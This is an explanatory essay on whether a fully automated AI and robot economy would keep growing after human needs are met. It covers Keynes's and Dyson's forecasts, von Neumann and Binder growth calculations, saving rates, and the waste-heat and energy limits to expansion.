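# Would an AI economy keep expanding after human needs are met?

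## The question and the ideas it rests on

An economy in which AI systems and robots did all the work, including building more robots, could grow without people. Its owners could let it level off once everyone had good homes, food and medicine, or they could keep turning its output into more factories and power plants, on Earth and later in space, until it captured most of the Sun's light. People also value things that more factories do not supply, such as free time, pleasant surroundings and one another's company. Nobody knows which of these aims would prevail, or who would decide.

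People predicted both outcomes long before AI. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to become rich enough to lose interest in getting richer. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson expected intelligent species to keep growing until they surrounded their stars.

### Two forecasts

Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) during a slump, to argue that the slump hid a long rise. His case rested on compound interest. If the world's capital grew by 2 percent a year, it would be about seven times larger in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 percent a year as well. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, the economic problem would then be solved, or nearly so. People would still want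 something to do, so he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. (Working hours have fallen since, though nowhere near that far.)

The forecast depends on Keynes's distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs may have no limit, but he thought people would satisfy their absolute needs sooner than they expected and then turn their energies elsewhere.

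Keynes had little patience for people who would keep accumulating wealth after their needs were met. He wrote that the "purposive" man loves his cat only for its kittens, and the kittens only for theirs. He also borrowed a scene from Lewis Carroll in which a professor owes a tailor two thousand pounds and persuades him every year to wait another year for twice as much, so the tailor never gets paid. A growth-maximising economy reinvests everything it makes apart from what production itself uses up, so, like the tailor, it puts off its reward for as long as it lasts.

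Dyson had a different purpose. Astronomers had just begun listening for alien radio signals, and Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, wanted a method that did not depend on aliens choosing to transmit. He took our solar system as a model and asked how far its inhabitants could expand. Humanity then used at most about 10¹³ watts, by his generous estimate, and the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶. At 1 percent growth a year, population and industry would expand a trillionfold in some 3,000 years, which is very little time in the life of a star. For material he looked to Jupiter. Taking the planet apart would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years, and its mass, spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would make a layer two or three metres thick. That would be enough to live on and to hold the machinery for collecting sunlight. Such an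 object would give off its waste heat as infrared radiation, which telescopes could look for. (Astronomers have looked, so far without a confirmed find.)

The arithmetic is correct. A trillionfold expansion takes about 2,800 years at 1 percent a year, and about 1,400 at the 2 percent Keynes assumed for capital. Dyson and Keynes therefore disagreed about what drives growth, not about how it compounds. Dyson relied on "Malthusian pressures", named after the economist Thomas Malthus. On this view, living things multiply until they run short of resources, so they end up using whatever they can reach. Keynes's forecast held only if population did not grow much. Neither premise applies straightforwardly to an economy whose workers are made in factories, because someone chooses how many to make.

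Dyson also claimed less than people often credit him with. He wrote that this may have happened in other systems, but that he was not arguing it "will happen in our system". Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) records a 2008 interview in which he called the idea "a little joke".

### Dyson spheres and the Kardashev scale

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. Dyson's paper refers to a shell, but he told readers who wrote in that a solid shell is mechanically impossible and that he had imagined many separate objects, each on its own orbit, according to Wikipedia's *Dyson sphere*. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he said science-fiction writers had turned his "artificial biosphere" into a rigid structure he never quite had in mind.

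The usual measure of expansion on this scale comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 sorted civilisations by the power they use. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) reproduces his definitions. Type I was roughly the Earth of his day, at 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II harnesses the energy of its own star, at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Kardashev gave a finished Dyson sphere as the example. Type III has the energy of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the index K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) sets out this version, in which Type I rises to 10¹⁶ watts and Type II is 10²⁶. Each whole step on the index multiplies power by ten billion.

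According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), humanity is now between 0.55 and 0.76 on the Kardashev scale, depending on the exact definition, and at the pace since 1975 it would reach Type I around 2500. Kardashev, like Dyson, assumed growth of 1 percent a year, which put Type II about 3,200 years away. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) compares that assumption with six decades of data on world energy production and finds a poor fit. An economy of self-copying machines might match neither the assumed growth nor the historical record.

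### What an economy does with its output

Consumption is output that people use for its own sake, such as a meal, a concert or a house to live in. Investment is output used to make more output later, such as a lathe, a solar farm or a robot that builds robots. The saving rate is the share of income that people invest rather than consume.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a calculation of how fast automated industry could grow, distinguishes investment in new capital, which adds capacity, from investment that replaces worn-out capital. Little new capital is built today. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the remainder replaces old equipment. Binder's explanation is that there is little point in building extra factories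 when there is nobody to staff them. That reason would no longer apply if robots could do the work.

They would also change how leisure affects growth. In Keynes's world, an hour off work meant an hour's lost output, so a country that chose the fifteen-hour week would also grow more slowly. In a fully automated economy, the factories would keep running even if everyone stopped working. Growth would depend on how the people who control the machines divide output between consumption and investment, and on how much land, material and sunlight they leave unused.

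That last part concerns amenities, which are things people value for the quality of life they give, such as quiet, landscape, clean air and attractive places. Amenities are hard to capture in economic statistics. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of a slight improvement in the weather, which makes life better without changing what anyone produces. But amenities can compete with production for the same space, as when solar panels fill a valley and spoil the view.

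### Why the question is about physical output

Economists usually measure growth by real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Real GDP is a poor guide for this question because it weights goods by their prices, which machine production would drastically change. Physical output, the quantity of goods and energy produced, is a better measure.

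Trammell explains the problem through the formula behind the statistic. Real growth is a weighted average of the growth rates of individual goods:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. Suppose machine-made goods double in quantity every year while their price halves. Their share of spending then stays put. If that share is 1 percent, and everything else grows by 1 percent a year, measured growth is about 2 percent. The factories are doubling annually and the headline figure looks like an ordinary year.

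New goods can lower measured growth further. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1 percent a year. As people fill up on food, they spend more of their money on quartets, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. Yet everyone is better off, because they have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music too. In Trammell's more extreme version, one good after another becomes free and unlimited, buyers keep moving on to whatever is still scarce, and measured growth never changes.

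GDP can still capture an expansion, because it counts new machines as well as consumer goods. If owners spent most of their income on machines, the machines would have a large weight in GDP and measured growth would be enormous. Trammell regards this as a natural central case for a fully automated world, but he still sees about a 50% chance that measured growth never exceeds ten times its present rate.

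A bet on an internet forum shows how far apart the two measures can be. In *Which occurs first*, the proposer bet that a Dyson sphere would arrive before a fivefold rise in real GDP, and Gabe Weil, a professor, bet on GDP. At the historical American growth rate of 3.2 percent, a fivefold rise takes about 51 years. The bet's "Dyson sphere" is easier to reach than the name suggests, because it means any human power consumption above 17 exawatts (1.7 × 10¹⁹ watts). That is a million times what humanity uses now but only about one 22-millionth of the Sun's output, or 1.3 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale.

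One reader objected that building such a thing would surely expand the economy far more than fivefold. It might, but that depends on demand, specifically on how much of their income people would be spending on energy and collectors at the time. By the share-weighted formula, if power and the equipment for collecting it held a steady 5 percent of spending and nothing else grew, a millionfold increase in both would only double GDP. The share would have to be about 12 percent for the same increase to produce a fivefold rise.

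Other bettors have also had to decide how to measure growth. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet on fast growth against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, official American real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Under those terms, they could lose even if the number of robots were growing rapidly. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Bryan Caplan agreed to wording that avoids this problem by measuring world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially".

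Physical output is also hard to measure, because adding tonnes of steel to kilowatt-hours requires some weighting. The weights don't affect measured growth if every industry grows at the same rate, which is one reason growth calculations often assume that case. Trammell recommends simply tracking energy use to measure expansion into space.

### Could it, would anyone want it, could anyone stop it

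Arguments on this subject often slide between three separate questions.

One question is whether a machine economy could expand that far. That depends on how fast factories can copy themselves, what they would run short of, and how hard the engineering is. People have studied these issues less than the confident talk of Dyson spheres suggests. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, says that almost nobody tries to estimate how difficult such structures would be to build, even with a vast supply of capable AI workers.

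Another question is whether consumers, the owners of the machines, governments, or conceivably the AI systems themselves would want the expansion. Showing that expansion is possible does not settle this. Vasco Grilo made the point about Binder's work when he reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder. In Grilo's view, the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

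The remaining question is whether people who do not want the economy to keep expanding could stop those who do. Keynes did not address this. He expected some people to go on blindly pursuing wealth, and said only that the rest of us would no longer have to applaud them. Losing that approval would do little to restrain someone whose factories are doubling. Binder thinks a ban would be very hard to sustain, because almost any country could host an automated economy and the gains from breaking the ban would be huge.

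If a majority can enforce limits, its preferences decide whether the economy keeps expanding. If nobody can stop a determined minority, one willing builder is enough to continue the expansion, even when most people have had enough. Trammell told Epoch AI that people might become satiated and slow growth to make the world safer, but that military rivalry might instead keep them racing even though each would rather slow down.

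### What "needs are met" can mean

The lowest standard is subsistence, meaning enough food, shelter and medicine to stay alive and healthy. A far more generous one is to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. Binder estimates that this would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting things that cheap production would make affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

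A factor of ten is large in ordinary economics but small here. The table rests on the crude assumption that energy use rises in proportion to output.

| Level | Power (watts) | Kardashev index | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use now | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.72 | 0 |
| Tenfold output, roughly a wealthy American's standard for all | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| Type I, on Sagan's version | 10¹⁶ | 1.0 | 9 |
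| "Dyson sphere" in the forum bet | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 | 20 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 | 44 |

Even if Binder's figure were too low by a factor of a hundred, everyone would be wealthy by about the tenth of the 44 doublings. Nearly all of the disputed expansion lies beyond any standard of living people have now.

The most demanding meaning of "needs are met" is satiation, the point at which more of a good, or of all goods, adds nothing a person wants. People clearly become satiated in particular goods, but whether they ever do in goods as a whole is much less clear, because new ones keep appearing. In an Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagines the Golden Horde, the Mongol successor state, with horses as its only consumer good. Five horses are better than one, but no number of horses would match the life of a middle-class American today. A Mongol could have had all the horses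 he wanted and still have wanted, without knowing it, many goods that didn't exist yet. Trammell imagines that future goods will include pills that make people immortal.

Keynes wrote that it will remain reasonable to accumulate wealth for others even after it stops making sense to do so for oneself. A person whose own needs are all met can therefore still want production to continue for other people, perhaps including people not yet born.

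## Calculations of how fast an economy grows if it consumes nothing

The mathematician John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) calculates how fast an economy could grow if its workers consumed only the necessities of life and everything else went back into production. Von Neumann had presented the result at Princeton in 1932, and a German version appeared in 1938. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* quotes the economist Richard Goodwin, who reported on the paper for a colleague at the time and judged it "totally unrealistic". Goodwin later considered this judgment the greatest intellectual mistake of his career.

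In his model, von Neumann assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit, and he treated workers' food and shelter as one more input to production. No human economy works like that, because raising a worker takes about twenty years and workers want more than necessities. Robots fit the assumptions about labour much better, because a factory can make as many as it has materials for and they have no use for consumer goods.

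### How von Neumann's model works

The model begins with a list of goods and a list of processes for making them. Each process turns fixed quantities of some goods into fixed quantities of others in one period. Doubling all of a process's inputs doubles all of its outputs. Machines count as both inputs and outputs. For example, a process that uses a new lathe yields its product and a lathe one period older, which counts as a different good.

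Von Neumann looked for a state in which every part of the economy grows by the same factor, α, each period. If process i uses aᵢⱼ of good j, makes bᵢⱼ of it and runs at intensity xᵢ, then for every good j

α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ

The left side is the amount of the good the economy needs as input next period, and the right side is the amount it makes this period. The Von Neumann growth rate is α − 1 per period, where α is the largest value any mix of processes can achieve.

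Prices obey a matching rule. If yⱼ is the price of good j and β is one plus the interest rate, then for every process i

β Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≥ Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ

No process can earn more than the going interest rate, because competitors would copy it until the extra profit disappeared. Nobody runs a process that earns less, and any good in surplus is free.

Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α equals β in every solution. An economy that reinvests everything therefore grows at its interest rate, and the production methods alone determine both. HET Website explains the proof as a game in which a producer chooses the processes that give the most growth while competition sets the prices that leave the least profit. Both choices lead to the same number, which is below one if the available methods use up more than they make, and the economy then shrinks.

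### An example with steel and robots

Suppose an economy makes only steel and robots, and production uses up all its inputs each period. One unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.3 robots. One robot takes 0.4 units of steel and 0.1 robots. To find the growth rate, look for a batch of s steel and r robots whose inputs are the same batch shrunk by some fraction λ:

0.2s + 0.4r = λs

0.3s + 0.1r = λr

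The values of λ that solve these equations, called eigenvalues, are 0.5 and −0.2. Only the larger one gives positive quantities of both goods, in the ratio of 4 steel to 3 robots. Making a batch in that ratio takes inputs half its size, so the economy can double each period. For example, it can turn 4 steel and 3 robots into 8 steel and 6 robots, because making the larger batch takes 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 steel and 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 robots.

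A unit of steel and a robot have the same price here, because each takes half a unit of inputs in total. Both sell for twice what their inputs cost, so the interest rate is 100 percent per period, the same as the growth rate. An economy that started with a different mix would eventually run short of one good while the other lay idle, and it would grow more slowly until it corrected the mix.

Now suppose people consume half of everything. That leaves 4 of the 8 steel and 3 of the 6 robots, which is just enough to make 8 steel and 6 robots again, so the economy doesn't grow. If people consume a quarter, it grows by 50 percent each period.

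### Binder's calculation for the American economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by Binder, applies this method to the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each industry buys from every other. Binder divides the economy into 398 sectors and adds, for each one, the buildings and equipment it needs and how fast they wear out. He also counts the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, which raises the total stock of capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

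Most equipment lasts for years, unlike the inputs in the steel-and-robot example, so the equation changes a little. With only one good, it would be

g = (1 − a − d) / k

where a is the materials needed for a dollar of yearly output, d is the cost of replacing worn-out capital, and k is the capital needed. If a dollar of output takes 40 cents of materials, 10 cents of replacements and a dollar's worth of plant, 50 cents remain for building new plant and the economy can grow at 0.5 a year. In the full calculation a, d and k become tables with a row and a column for every sector, and g again comes from an eigenvalue.

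Binder first assumes that labour costs nothing, then adds two sectors to replace it. One makes robot bodies, which he prices at $30,000 each. A robot working almost round the clock does the work of about four people. The other runs data centres. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. The 130 figure depends on Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000.

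Replacing labour takes a small share of output in the fastest-growing economy, with 1.4 percent going to robot making and 0.5 percent to data centres. In the detailed results of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold rise in these costs, with plants working round the clock, cuts growth from 0.79 a year to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Binder nevertheless writes that such a rise would make no significant difference to growth. A tenfold rise also covers only part of Carlsmith's range.

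Binder also allows for the poorer deposits that growth would require mining. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about as much again, from ores whose copper content has already fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent. But metal mining is such a small industry that poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Energy has a larger effect. His main estimate doubles the capital needed for all mining, including oil and gas, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 a year. This allowance may be too small, because his own estimates for an economy run entirely on nuclear power, or on solar power with batteries, are 0.50 and 0.45 at projected 2030 costs.

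The last allowance is for delays. A factory under construction ties up materials that could otherwise have been producing more machines, and the loss is larger the faster everything else is growing. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a one-sector economy, where growth with a delay of τ years solves

g = κe^(−gτ)

and κ is the growth rate without any delay. If κ is 0.8 and the delay is one year, growth is about 0.49. Doubling κ to 1.6 raises growth only to about 0.75, so in a very fast economy it pays more to build sooner than to build better factories.

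The main estimate assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for several ways of running the plants. In emergency operation, the plants run round the clock, as in wartime, but stop for maintenance. The last column of the table assumes they never stop. Each row includes the allowances in the rows above it.

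| Allowance added | Plants run as now | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption, by the Ramsey rule | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between emergency operation and running every hour of the week. If it consumed nothing, it would then grow at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year and double every 9 to 14 months. Today, physical output takes decades to double.

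To check whether American industry is unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He excluded Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates measured output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data looked faulty. Results for the other 16 ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States also came out at 0.54, below the 0.61 in the table, because this version used only 45 broad sectors. So the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the American economy, though any flaw in the method would affect every country.

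*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, estimating that fully autonomous robot factories could replicate themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economists' models of AI and growth and found that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. This supports Binder's choice to leave research out of his calculation. However, the results agree mostly because they share the premise that machines can make all the inputs to machines, including the labour, and almost any model with that premise gives fast growth.

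### Getting there from today's economy

The rates in the table apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which no present economy has. In that mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States now, and construction makes up nearly 20 percent, compared with 5 percent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from the present mix to the fastest-growing one. It holds consumption at its present level so that nobody becomes poorer during the shift.

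Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them today. Energy is the slowest essential sector to double, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. In emergency operation, energy output takes 2.4 years to double even with no delay between ordering a factory and running it, and about four years with realistic delays. By then the mix of sectors is nearly right for growth, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long.

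This behaviour follows from the turnpike theorem in economics. A driver going a long way often does best to head for the motorway first, even if it lies in the wrong direction. Similarly, a planner with a long enough horizon should first move the economy to its fastest-growing mix of goods, keep it there for most of the period, and switch near the end to the goods the planner wants. A planner who wanted only as many concert halls as possible in thirty years would spend most of those years building machine tools. An economy working towards consumption could therefore look, for a long time, just like one growing for its own sake.

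### What consumption costs in growth

In the steel-and-robot example, consuming half of output stopped growth. In Binder's automated economy, reinvesting half still lets both output and the flow of goods to people double every 20 months. The results differ because the example counts all output, half of which goes to replace the steel and robots used up in production, so consuming the other half leaves nothing for growth. Binder counts only what remains after materials and repairs, and consuming half of that roughly halves growth.

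Halving the range of 0.59 to 0.95 gives doubling times of about 28 to 18 months, so Binder's 20 months is towards the optimistic end. Doubling in 20 months is still extremely fast by any historical standard.

How much would people choose to consume? The standard way for economists to answer is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

g = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the return on investment, which in this setting is the Von Neumann growth rate. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. The elasticity of marginal utility, θ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a little extra consumption if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2.

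The rule comes from comparing consumption now with consumption later. A unit of output invested now returns 1 + r units next year. Each of those units is worth less than a unit today, partly because people prefer not to wait (ρ) and partly because they will be richer by then (θg). Under the best plan, the extra units exactly make up for this loss in value, so r = ρ + θg, which rearranges to g = (r − ρ)/θ.

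With this rule, Binder gets growth of 0.32 a year in emergency operation, which doubles output in about 2.2 years, and 0.57 with plants running every hour of the week, which doubles it in about 1.2 years. His figures fit a discount rate of about 0.10 and an elasticity of about 1.5. For the second case, (0.95 − 0.10) / 1.5 is 0.57. A discount rate of 10 percent a year is high, but Binder notes that fast AI-driven growth might come with political instability or a real chance of catastrophe, and people who doubt they will see the future have less reason to save for it.

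The growth rate depends heavily on the elasticity. Binder cites estimates from about 1 to 2, and a survey by Drupp and colleagues in which the answers of more than 200 economists averaged 1.35. If the return is 0.59 and the discount rate is 0.10, an elasticity of 1 gives growth of 0.49 a year and an elasticity of 2 gives half that, so output doubles within three years in both cases.

Dividing growth by the return gives the share of the surplus that people reinvest, which is about 55 and 60 percent in Binder's two cases. People now put little of their output into new capital, so the Ramsey rule predicts a large change in behaviour. It does so because a return of 59 percent a year gives people far more reason to save than a return of 5 percent. The rule also assumes that the elasticity stays constant however rich people become, so they always want to consume more.

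Saving matters less during the first few years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, ignoring construction delays, energy output takes 2.6 years to double if people save half of output, 3.8 years if they save 30 percent (close to today's rate), and just under six years if they save 20 percent. Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the machinery industry can't expand quickly enough to use the money. Within a few years, an economy that saves 60 to 80 percent is also consuming more than one that saves little.

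### Chips, old factories and tasks that resist automation

Some readers of Binder's series doubted that chip production could double every year, because chip plants are among the most complicated factories and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that builders can make up for long lead times by starting more plants. He conceded that he had not studied chips in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside one of the larger sectors.

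A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each sector its own construction delay and adds extra time for chip plants to start working properly. The calculated growth rate is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 under the simpler treatment of delays. But this version assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays and builds everything at the fastest speed yet demonstrated. Chips seem more likely to slow the first few doublings, when the industry is starting from its present size, than to limit growth in the long run.

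Another objection is that the calculation holds technology fixed at its 2017 level, but this mostly makes it too cautious. Companies designed their production methods for expensive labour and cheap financing, and an automated economy would reverse both conditions. It would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. It could also return to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because industry replaced workers with machines.

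Redesigning production along these lines, using methods that exist or once existed, gives growth of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months. Binder calls this estimate a grab bag of effects and is much surer of some than of others. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, which by itself gives growth of 0.88 a year with fast construction. He did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores for the redesigned methods. One reader, an engineer, had separately estimated that a human-staffed machine shop could copy itself in about a year. Running it round the clock, using shorter-lived equipment and, above all, making everything five times smaller cut the estimate to about five weeks.

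The calculation does assume some technological progress, however, in the form of a $30,000 humanoid robot that can replace a manual worker. Custom-built humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Binder acknowledges that current models may lack the dexterity and intelligence for the job. He expects advanced AI to solve those problems, but the 2017 tables provide no evidence for or against this assumption about future engineering.

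The objection with the most support among economists is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain with weak links: each task depends on the others, and the slowest-improving ones hold back total output. In their model, freezing the set of automated tasks sharply reduces productivity growth, even while the machines doing those tasks keep improving.

Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear could move to the tasks that remain. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and he argues that someone would probably have automated the rest by then. He also points out that only industrial tasks count, so whether AI can replace babysitters or singers doesn't affect how fast factories grow.

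This is a good answer for the first few years. A twentyfold increase would probably be enough to give everyone a wealthy American's standard of living, but it is only a little over four of the 44 doublings needed to capture the Sun's whole output. Beyond the first four, his argument depends entirely on the last tasks being automated. Like von Neumann's, the calculation also assumes constant returns to scale, so it treats an economy a thousand times larger as a thousand copies of the present one. That assumption is reasonable for a few doublings and increasingly speculative after that.

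### The saving rate

Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. He has a strong case if people reinvest most of what the machines make. But growth could be slow even with full automation if the owners consume the surplus or leave the machines idle. At a saving rate of zero, his fully automated economy would produce a large, steady flow of goods without growing.

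The input-output tables show how much steel a lathe requires, but not how many lathes people would want. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that production data does not determine the saving rate and that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of it. Military rivalry could push saving very high, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could lower it. Binder therefore tries a range of saving rates for the transition, without predicting which one people would choose.

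## How far expansion could go before physical limits stop it

Even an economy that saves all its output eventually runs out of some resource. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, complain that people who expect physical limits to stop explosive growth rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow. For energy, we can make a rough estimate by counting how many times energy use could double before reaching the limit.

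Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶. The second figure is 1.9 × 10¹³ times the first, and

log₂(1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 44.1

which is where the earlier figure of 44 doublings comes from. If energy use grows continuously at a rate r, n doublings take 0.693n / r years. The table again assumes that energy use rises in proportion to physical output.

| Level | Power (watts) | Doublings from today | Years at 3% | Years at 15% | Years at one doubling a year |
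|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold output, roughly a wealthy American's standard for all | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 | 77 | 15 | 3 |
| Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5.9 | 137 | 27 | 6 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13.1 | 302 | 60 | 13 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44.1 | 1,020 | 204 | 44 |

Binder thinks a fully automated economy could give everyone a wealthy American's standard of living within a decade or so. Output could then double about 41 more times before reaching physical limits. A tenfold error in the inputs would change that number by only 3.3. Likewise, making everything ten times more energy-efficient would add only 3.3 doublings.

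Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how the growth rate of energy use affects when it reaches each physical limit. The time is t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use can grow before reaching the limit. For the Sun's whole output, k is 30.6, and growing five times faster reaches that limit five times sooner. They also estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to supply today's energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, the deuterium would last 680 years, and at 15 percent it would last 147.

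The arithmetic is sound, but the 15 percent growth rate is doubtful. The two authors take it from the recent growth in AI's electricity use and apply it to all energy use, though by their figures AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's own consumption would delay the projected capture of the Sun's output by about 40 years. There is also no particular reason to expect a five-year trend to continue for two centuries. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that stands to gain if industry moves into space, and the two authors call collecting solar power there "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing.

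### Why most of the growth would have to leave the Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. After six doublings, waste heat would reach about 2.6 watts per square metre, nearly as much as those gases now contribute and about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

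A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming follows a fourth root:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1

Here Q is the waste heat, F is the absorbed sunlight (about 240 watts per square metre) and T₀ is the Earth's present temperature, about 288 kelvin. At ten times today's energy use, the formula gives only about 0.1°C of warming, so waste heat would not stop everyone from becoming rich. The warming reaches 0.8°C after six doublings of today's energy use, 3°C after eight and 11°C after ten. If the economy's energy use doubled every year, warming would go from a mild 0.8°C to a ruinous 11°C in four years.

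These figures are probably a little low, because the formula holds the Earth's reflectivity fixed. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against detailed climate simulations of industrial regions, it gave 0.36°C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water after 14.4 doublings, or 67 years at 15 percent growth. Balbi and Lingam's formula, which accounts for the greenhouse effect, puts this about one doubling sooner.

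Solar panels on the ground add less heat than nuclear plants, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the planet anyway. They still add some, because they are usually darker than what they cover. If the Earth reflects 30 percent of its sunlight and the panels reflect 10 percent, the extra heat is 22 percent of the energy the panels absorb. Panels that turn 25 percent of the sunlight hitting them into electricity would add about 0.8 units of heat for each unit of electricity, though less over dark ground.

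Shading the planet would delay overheating, but not for long. At its present temperature, the Earth radiates about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, wherever the heat comes from. Even if people blocked all sunlight, their own energy use would produce that much heat after doubling 12.6 times.

Fuel and minerals constrain expansion less than heat does. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy four times larger would largely exhaust the world's oil, but the economy could then switch to other energy sources. Binder thinks there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's.

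In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, an independent researcher, estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy as the Earth receives, and room to shed the heat. That is 31 doublings on top of the Earth's 13. He suggests that people who wanted to keep the oceans free of floating solar platforms could move energy-intensive industries into space.

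Shulman also thinks the Earth could sustain about a million watts per person by harvesting 5 or 10 percent of its sunlight. That looks optimistic, because if nuclear plants supplied power equal to even 5 percent of that sunlight, the formula above gives nearly 6°C of warming. Solar panels would cause less, but how much less depends on how efficient they are and where people put them.

### How quickly power systems and robots could copy themselves

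Binder's figure of roughly one doubling a year assumes today's production methods. With better methods, one limit on the speed of growth is the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If the payback time is a year, the power supply cannot double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else slows it. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the best solar cells already have an energy payback time of less than a year, and he expects further progress to allow a doubling time of about a month.

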